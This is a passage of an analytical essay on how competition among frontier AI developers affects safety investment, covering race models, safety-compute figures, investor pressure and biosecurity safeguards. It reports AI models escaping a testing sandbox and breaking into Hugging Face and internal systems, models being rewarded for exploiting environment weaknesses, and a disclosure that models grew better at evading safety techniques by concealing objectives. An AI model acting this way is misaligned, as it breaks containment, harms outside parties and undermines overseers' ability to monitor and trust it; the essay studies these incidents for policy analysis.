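One of their examples sets g at ½, α at 2 and β at 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With the danger at 0.9, both firms would rather pace. But a leader that paces while its rival races regardless earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit rate, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. In this middle range, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other starts racing. The firms in the example care only about their own profits, so any concern for the public would make pacing easier.

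Great danger is more likely to stop a race that is still in its early stages. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

A firm's ability to pause and start again also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, a firm that stops cannot restart, and both firms racing forever can be an equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that developers will race however large the catastrophe might be. The winner and loser would suffer equally, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a developer's choice between winning and losing.

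A change to the two-developer game shows where this argument holds. Suppose the risk of catastrophe jumps to 25% as soon as one developer goes fast, and a second fast developer adds nothing. If its rival is fast, a developer that is careful only lowers its chance of winning the prize without reducing the risk, so it goes fast however large its private loss from a catastrophe would be. If its rival is careful, it prefers to be careful too once that loss is above 62.5. Above that level, both developers being careful and both going fast are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

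The disagreement is partly about whether one developer's precautions still help when its rival is reckless. They clearly help prevent accidents in the developer's own laboratory, but they may do very little to stop an attacker who can switch to another company's model when the first refuses to help.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines a similar question for countries, which choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It also counts the harm of being dominated by the winner, and still argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

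Firms may also wait for a competitor to take the first risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two firms that can release an AI system now or spend a period testing it privately. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, but it also shows everyone whether the system is safe. Because the two firms use similar methods, each can learn a good deal about its own system from the other's release.

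As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms at first release too early, which the economists call a race to the bottom. At higher risk, one or both wait for the other to go first, even when their joint profits would be higher if both released. When the risk is higher still, neither releases, and competition makes no difference. A race to the bottom is more likely when the first firm to release gains a large advantage, or when the two systems are similar. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which the economists call fear of missing out.

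Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm is large, it is usually best for the public if nobody releases early, so waiting for a rival may benefit the public even if it hurts the firms' profits. Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for a model whose weights anyone has been able to download, or for a disaster that is over before anyone can react.

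### Openness between rivals

The models' results seem to conflict on whether developers should know more about their rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more knowledge raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with µ at 2 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows anyone's capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

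Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival notices. The longer progress stays hidden, the more tempting this becomes, and in the middle range of danger a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. They suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, follow their internal work.

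The results differ because Armstrong's teams act only once, so knowing about a rival can only affect how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so they can respond when they know a rival is breaking away, and the prospect of that response discourages rivals from trying. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, which is closer to the second case, but a final sprint towards a decisive breakthrough could be closer to the first.

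Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability research at once. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's work speeds up everyone's progress and endangers everyone, including that developer. In the model, developers slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced. In practice, they would publish late or withhold some work, and foreign competitors could read whatever they published. The model also has no attackers, but publishing research could help someone misuse the results even if it prevented a loss of control.

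### What people do in a laboratory race

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to run competing companies in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied.

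A winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers found practically no difference in caution between the 60% and 90% groups, though they had predicted before the experiment that the 90% group would be more careful. People who liked risk in a separate test did not choose Unsafe more often either.

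The design may explain the first of these results. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe round out of nine would win. Even with a 90% maximum risk, that round would carry only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player could expect about 99 points instead of the 59 from a tie. Lowering the maximum to 60% makes this only slightly more attractive. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation (although one figure caption in the paper reverses the difference). But two players in that group who always chose Unsafe would have earned slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so they had little reason to choose Safe.

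The rival's last choice mattered more. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but also suggests that some people will be careful as long as the other side is.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. The estimates are reversed after a player had chosen Unsafe, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

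Online volunteers playing for points may not behave like executives who manage billions of dollars and answer to a board. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt many other people. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Giving some players the same choices without a rival would test that directly.

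## What is known of developers' actual safety effort

There is little evidence of how careful AI developers are, because they keep most information about their safety work private. Some of it became public in 2026 through voluntary disclosures, a share prospectus and a series of serious accidents.

### Why safety spending is hard to measure

No accounting standard defines what counts as safety, so each developer decides for itself. Two developers could therefore report the same figure but do very different amounts of safety work.

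Counting safety staff avoids some of this, but headcount becomes a weaker measure of effort as AI does more of the safety work. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, according to Nolan. Ten researchers directing hundreds of AI agents may do more work than fifty people could a few years ago, so a falling share of safety staff would not prove that effort was falling. But Anthropic also warned that a misaligned model could undermine the research it does, in which case the extra work might be worth very little.

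Testing time is similarly hard to interpret. Developers usually test several versions of a model while it is still training, so testing has no clear start date. Automated tests can also do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter test period may mean either less care or better tools. It would be more useful to know how long testers had with the final version, and whether a bad result could still have delayed the release.

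Competition is one reason outsiders see so little. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

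### The available figures

Anthropic has published the most direct figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI took about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since Anthropic's models do some of its safety research. The estimate covers a single week and uses the company's own definition of safety work.

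Gan's model of a three-way race assumed a similar share, 5%, but of all computing power, including the power used to serve customers. Anthropic's share for safety research would be lower than 6% if it were also measured against all computing power.

Anthropic's spending on computing gives a rough upper limit on how much of it, in dollars, goes to safety. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, and the July share had held for the whole quarter, safety would have received about $600 million, or 3.6% of the quarter's sales. The true amount must be well below this, because much of the computing power serves customers.

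Even a small share of a developer's computing budget can be a large sum. If only a fifth of Anthropic's current computing bill pays for research, 6% of that research spending comes to about $480 million a year, more than the $433 million the company spent on all its computing in 2023. You finds that Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so a developer could be spending far more on safety than before even if safety's share of the budget has fallen.

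The danger may be growing quickly too. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. METR had about 11 weeks of access, from mid-August to late October. It takes no payment from developers for this work, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. In the middle of those 11 weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. METR's figure compares one year with the next, so it is very weak evidence of whether Anthropic changed pace after the essay.

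The clearest figure for OpenAI concerns one safeguard, a system it introduced in August 2026 to monitor its riskiest research. The company said the system added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered, which makes monitoring about a sixth of the new total. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for this. OpenAI's 20% covers one measure applied to its most dangerous work, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which covers all safety work as a share of all research.

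Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two ways a developer can get more computing power for safety. It can take the computing power from capability research, which delays new models, or from customers, which loses the company business but leaves its development dates unchanged. In Gan's main case, a rule that takes it from customers, with most of the extra safety work done early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one percentage point more.

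If that is right, a developer could do much more safety research without falling behind its rivals on capability, which would weaken the third premise. But the model treats the supply of computing power as already committed. A company that turned customers away would have less money to buy the next generation of chips, so it might fall behind a year or two later.

None of these figures can show that developers spend too little. OpenAI's accident in the summer of 2026 may be better evidence, because it points to a specific measure the company could have afforded but did not take.

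### OpenAI's accident and the warnings before it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models got out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They also reached other outside accounts and some of OpenAI's own internal systems.

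*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August. Around the end of May, an internal team had seen AI agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

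The report also described a training run in which models increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when the tools they were supposed to use did not work. The training process sometimes rewarded them for this, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI's public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses what went wrong, including difficult tasks "without a safe exit" and how far the company's safeguards covered its internal tests.

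A month later, on 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described warnings from months before the break-in. Two employees had told top executives by email that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the employees' messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response is based on what the two employees told its reporters. Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded serious flaws they found in its systems.

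A Chinese summary of the article, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, reports OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its development and recognised that it needed to improve faster.

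### How far competition was to blame

The executives' reply is the best evidence in this case that speed came before safety. But even a company without competitors can have an urgent release date, because customers are waiting and investors expect growth. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, did point to competition. He said in the *Times* report that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about protecting its infrastructure. His opinion is informed, but he is outside the company, and confirming it would take a document or a witness from inside.

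According to the same Chinese summary, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed similar accidents, in which their models got out of testing environments and attacked outside systems. Capable models may be hard to contain, or all four companies may have been in too much of a hurry. The number of companies involved doesn't show which explanation is right, because all four were competing to develop AI.

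Of the four companies, OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, and experts considered some of its cases among the most troubling. All four are in the same race, so the race does not easily explain why OpenAI did worse. Its own management probably deserves some of the blame, although a company that investigates more thoroughly will also find more incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, blamed both poor controls and a careless training process, but thought other AI companies were not much better.

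The complaint about outside researchers also suggests a cultural problem. Fixing a flaw that exposes staff messages should not take many people away from building the next model, so competition is a weak excuse for ignoring it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, recommended in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. That power lets leaders, who are under the most pressure to meet a release date, overrule people who want to delay it.

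Some failures would be hard to avoid even at a company with plenty of time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 judgement that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's newest model, had done so well on most autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. More money could not have produced a better test that week. But rivals can copy research on better tests, so the industry may well have underfunded it in earlier years.

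OpenAI itself suffered much of the damage from its accident. The models broke into its systems, it stopped part of its training for two weeks, and the attorney general of Alabama sent it a subpoena. Even a selfish company that had foreseen all this would probably have paid for closer monitoring in the spring, so the accident also doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI knowingly left others to bear the risk. It seems more likely that executives with a deadline misjudged a danger that some of their own staff could see. Competition may have been the reason for the deadline, but heavier liability would have helped only if it had led the executives to take the warnings more seriously.

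The accident is nevertheless fairly good evidence that OpenAI was spending too little on one safety measure. After the break-in, it introduced the closer monitoring that the two employees had said was lacking, and accepted a 20% increase in the computing cost of the work concerned. OpenAI already had warnings from the two employees' emails, what the internal team saw in the spring, and the alert of 27 June. These warnings weaken the objection OpenAI could make, that an accident always makes a precaution look like better value.

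### Resignations and calls to slow down

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs in one week of February 2026. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. These resignations are weak evidence that developers invest too little in safety. People who give up jobs at leading AI companies to issue such warnings are probably sincere, but the most worried employees are also the most likely to leave, and someone can think AI is too dangerous to build no matter how much its developer spends on safety.

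The company leaders' next statements are more relevant to the third premise. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that within days of the September resignation, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. Altman wrote that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs" but that slowing down would be well worth it. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) He also said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", so he at least concedes that the pressure exists.

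When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow its own work. Less than a month later, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic agreed unilaterally to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A developer loses little of its lead by admitting evaluators, compared with delaying a model. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when Anthropic loosened its own safety framework, it also cited the danger that rivals would press on while one developer paused.

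All this is what one would expect if developers feared losing their place, but executives also have reasons to exaggerate that fear. Exaggerating it helps them excuse their haste and strengthens the case for letting them coordinate despite competition law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful labs from one country agree on how fast the technology should advance. Such an agreement could protect the public, but it could also protect the leading labs from smaller competitors such as Cohere. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that outside auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies make their promises firm and public.

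People in the industry expressed similar fears to Axios, saying that the race for dominance might be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). Their view helps explain why so many proposals for slowing down involve every leading developer at once. But their testimony describes a general pressure and does not identify any test that a developer cut short because of a rival.

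### Pressure from investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains unusually frank warnings. Nolan reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline as a result". But a company that sells shares has a legal reason to mention anything that might go badly wrong, since investors can sue over risks it left out. The warnings are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic thinks could happen than of how much it spends to prevent it.

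In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan centres on having AI develop better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. That comes close to formally stating the third premise, in a document for which the company is legally answerable. Using AI to develop better AI is also the kind of development that Amodei most wants to slow. In his September essay, he proposed that governments consider a speed limit on AI systems that can improve themselves without human help.

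Recent sales give some idea of how much business a developer loses by falling behind. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter of 2026 as difficult for Anthropic, whose models compared less well with OpenAI's and whose growth slowed. Its sales were still 45% higher than in the previous quarter. Customers evidently notice which models are better, but Anthropic's weaker position only slowed its growth over those three months. A developer that spent a few extra weeks on testing might lose some sales and still grow very fast.

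Stock market investors may be less patient. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic held back, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Anthropic's leaders could then face hostile questions about each quarter's results even if they had made the right decision.

Those investors cannot force a faster release by voting for it. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The arrangement still gives Anthropic's leaders room to make decisions that investors dislike.

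Investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital and harder to attract staff who expect part of their pay in stock. The company has plenty of cash for now, but its computing commitments are far larger, so it cannot ignore investors for long.

OpenAI put off its own share sale. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This suggests he expected such decisions to be harder at a listed company. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to wait. It was dealing with the aftermath of the break-in and a state investigation, and buyers of its shares would have asked about both.

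As a private company, OpenAI does not have to answer to public shareholders every quarter, but it still needs investors. At the time of Altman's statement, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors can be more patient than public shareholders, and a few large ones can question managers about safety in detail. But they would be just as worried if a rival had a better model.

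## What it means for weak incentives to amplify a harm

Pressure from investors and rivals matters to the public only if it makes some harm more likely or worse. Amplification is the expected harm at the current level of safety investment minus the expected harm at the level that would be best for society.

The developer with no competitors turned down a $10 million measure that would have cut its yearly risk of a $5.5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If removing the last 1% would cost another $80 million a year, more than the $55 million it would save, the best level of safety includes the first measure but not the second. That level would reduce expected harm from $110 million a year to $55 million, so amplification is $55 million a year. The remaining $55 million comes from the technology itself, and better incentives would not remove it.

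### Estimates of the gap

Nobody has measured amplification for frontier AI. The closest evidence is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and could revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons. They considered two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations took no new precautions against AI risks and one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. With those efforts, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for the centralisation of power.

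Cost-effective precautions roughly match the best level of precaution for society, so these gaps of 7 to 9 percentage points resemble estimates of amplification. But the gaps reflect failures to act by governments as well as developers, and each expert had to imagine which precautions the second scenario involved. Any harm above $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, a fairly low threshold that a single bad hurricane can reach.

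Gan's model gives a much larger gap, between a 75% risk in a race and 6% under a common rule, but it uses assumed figures and counts only the developers' interests. The public might want a risk well below 6%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that, even if advanced AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, society should build it only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%.

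The same paper calls underinvestment in safety "colossal" because the world spends almost none of its income on it. The paper calculates what society should pay by comparing a risky AI with one that the payment guarantees will turn out well. This shows how much that guarantee would be worth, but not how much safety another billion dollars would buy today.

### Thinner safeguards and less time to prepare

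Low safety investment can increase harm in two ways. A developer may release a model with weaker safeguards than it could have had, or developers may reach a dangerous capability before safety researchers and the rest of society are ready for it.

Gan points out that serving fewer customers to do more safety research improves safeguards, but only slowing capability research also provides more time. That time helps only if people learn something from it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If the research taught nothing, even a common rule would not slow development.

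Racing developers offset part of the benefit of more productive safety research by shifting computing power to capability. When safety research in that model becomes 25% more productive, they raise capability's share of their computing power from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls from 75% to 66%. If they had kept the share at 50%, the risk would have fallen to 63%.

Society outside the laboratories also needs time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The buffer ends because copying a known capability gets cheaper. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. In the meantime, power companies can repair their computer systems and governments can plan for attacks.

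A race does not necessarily shorten this buffer. If it brings both the frontier model and its cheap copies forward by a year, the time between them is unchanged, but society still loses a year of any preparation already under way, such as replacing old software. The buffer shrinks if the followers catch up faster. Toner also worries about several new threats arriving at once, leaving defenders with less time for each.

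*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) counts society's useful preparation time from when a developer tells governments what its model can do. By this measure, a developer can extend that time by reporting a capability early, without delaying a product. But a report helps only if someone acts on it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urges more of this work alongside limits on the models.

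### How harms combine across developers

Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models. Nine of them fail to stop 1% of attempts at misuse, and the tenth fails to stop 50%. The average failure rate is 5.9%, but an attacker who knows which developer is weakest will succeed half the time.

If the nine careful developers cut their failure rate to 0.1%, the average would fall to about 5.1%, and this attacker would still succeed half the time. Bringing the tenth developer up to the others' original standard would cut the attacker's chance of success to 1%.

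| What the attacker does | Chance of success if all ten developers are careful | Chance of success if one is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks a model at random | 1% | 5.9% |
| Picks the weakest model | 1% | 50% |
| Tries all ten | 9.6% | 54% |

The last row assumes that the developers' failures are unrelated. If one trick defeats several companies' filters, trying more models helps the attacker less. The weakest developer's model also helps the attacker only if it is capable enough for the task. If only one in fifty of the attempts that got past its filters produced useful help, the attacker would do no better with it than with a careful developer's model.

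Someone planning a biological attack can choose a model in this way, and so can a government looking for surveillance tools. Other harms, such as job losses from automation or wrong answers to customers, depend more on total use, so a careless developer contributes to them in proportion to its share of that use. If the tenth developer in the example handled 2% of all use, the overall failure rate would be just under 2%.

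An accident that needs no attacker may follow a different rule. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model two possibilities: either any developer can cause a disaster, or only the winner of the race can. Suppose two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and a third has a 50% chance. The total risk is about 60% under the first possibility and, if each developer is equally likely to win, about 23% under the second. Some of the paper's advice on which developer a government should subsidise depends on which possibility is right.

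Open-weight models are an extreme case of weak safeguards, because anyone can download the trained parameters and remove the protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that a developer cannot take back a released model. One person who strips out the safeguards can pass the altered model to many others. The framework recommends that developers evaluate these models more conservatively before release and consider how well society could cope with misuse. But the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run or modify, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to pose most of the danger at the frontier.

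Once an open model is as capable as a closed one, the closed model's filters no longer stop an attacker who can run the open model. For this kind of misuse, much of the value of a frontier developer's safeguards comes from delaying attackers until then.

A developer with weak safeguards may also lead its rivals to lower their standards. If attackers can easily switch to another developer's model, a careful company prevents less harm by improving its own filters and may decide the improvements are not worth the cost. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the way OpenAI's framework accounts for competition makes the company more willing to release dangerous capabilities.

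### Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's account

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: deliberate misuse, races between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. The paper treats a race as a danger in its own right, since competition could push armies into letting AI systems decide when to strike back. A race can also make the other three more likely.

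In one misuse scenario, a company saves money on information security to keep up with its rivals. One of its models leaks, and someone who wants to cause harm gets hold of it. In another scenario, a hurried research team mistakes a more capable model for a safer one. Development speeds up, leaving less time to learn how to control the next model, and the company eventually releases one that nobody can control.

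They also expect competition to drive automation. A company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that replaces them with cheaper AI systems, much as a clothing company with manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. As businesses hand more decisions to AI, people could come to depend on systems they no longer understand.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" draws its evidence about companies mostly from other industries. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing was competing with Airbus when it introduced the flight-control system behind two crashes that killed 346 people. At Bhopal in India, a pesticide company cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, and a gas leak there in 1984 killed thousands. For AI, the paper quotes a Microsoft executive's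 email, which said it would be a fatal error at that moment "to worry about things that can be fixed later".

These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show how often competition leads to disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues chose companies that had accidents, and many others face strong competition without one. Airbus, for example, faced the same competition as Boeing. At Bhopal, the pressure came from falling profits, which can make a company careless even if it is not racing a competitor. The paper's examples of organisational accidents also include Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and neither the Soviet state nor NASA was trying to beat a commercial rival to market.

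The account also does not estimate the size of the effect, such as how much more likely a leak becomes when a developer has three rivals instead of one, or how much of the risk would remain if all of them invested properly in safety. Its argument about automation is partly about competition between employers, which could continue even if every AI developer spent the right amount on safety.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed research on AI safety and ethics and found that papers on race incentives largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Their agreement that competition can have this effect is not evidence of how large the effect is.

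### A test for claims of amplification

Anyone who claims that competition has amplified a particular harm should be able to do three things:

1. Name the safety measure that is missing.
2. Show that competition is why it is missing.
3. Show that the measure would have reduced the harm.

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be, even with good records, to tell whether weak incentives amplified a harm. The rush to meet release dates suggests that competition contributed to the lack of closer monitoring, but executives may also have misjudged the danger. Closer monitoring might not have been enough, since the staff on call let the test continue after an alarm. A firm rule about when to stop might have helped more.

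A developer may lack a safety measure for reasons other than competition. Perhaps nobody knows how to build it, or the developer releases open weights because it values outside research and wide access. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests that developers might invest enough in safety to protect themselves if something limited competition between them. That may be true of a disaster that would destroy the developer too, but it is less convincing for accidents the developer would survive, since the company that turned down the $10 million measure had no competitors.

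Competition does not have to be the only cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the effect of the prize is multiplied by the effect of developers' disregard for the danger they create for each other, so no single percentage of the risk can be attributed to competition. It is more useful to ask whether a developer would have adopted a safety measure if its rivals had been required to do the same.

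Whether a measure would have reduced the harm depends on what else would have happened. A better filter at one company does little if the attacker would have used another company's model. Some measures might even make things worse. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher before she falls, so she is safer without it. Similarly, a precaution that delays an AI system's first failure could mean the system is more powerful when it fails.

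This argument assumes that failure is certain and that the precaution only postpones it. If researchers use the extra time to learn how to prevent the failure, the precaution helps.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he thinks many proposed precautions would leave society without practice at handling small failures, so a large one would come as a shock. If weaker models spread first, people can build up defences gradually. OpenAI's accident gives this some support, because a break-in that fell far short of a catastrophe led the company to watch its tests more closely. But the argument works only for harms that start small, and the first successful attack with a dangerous pathogen might be large.

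## Biosecurity: how thin safeguards could help an attacker

If someone used an AI model to help start a pandemic, nearly all the victims would be people with no connection to the company that built it. This externality should therefore distort a developer's choices most in biology. Yet at least one developer has turned away paying customers to reduce this risk, which a company that ignored harm to outsiders would have little reason to do.

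### What the safeguards cost

Before release, a developer can test a model for uplift, which is how much it increases someone's ability to do harm beyond what they could do with a search engine and other available means. The most convincing test, watching people work in a laboratory, is slow. The largest public trial took eight weeks and about 22,600 hours of paid participants' time, and its results came out six months after it ended, when newer models were already on sale.

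Testing a model with sets of expert questions is much quicker. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. That has to happen before training, and it may make the model worse at legitimate research on related subjects.

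Safety filters drive customers away. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. In August, new filters reduced these diversions by about 85%, but the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic in effect gave up some of its biology business to avoid delaying the release for all other uses, so its caution reduced its sales but did little to weaken its competitive position.

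Developers can win some of that business back by vetting users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetting can fail, however. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) warn in *BioTIER* that approved users may share their credentials, and that intent is harder to verify than identity.

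All these measures except removing training data depend on keeping the model's weights secure. Security takes staff and equipment and can slow down researchers, but a developer has a selfish reason to pay for it, because a competitor might steal the weights.

### How much AI helps

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article on the METR (2026) website. Its author helped run a large laboratory trial that tested whether a beginner could turn that kind of knowledge into working experiments.

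Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

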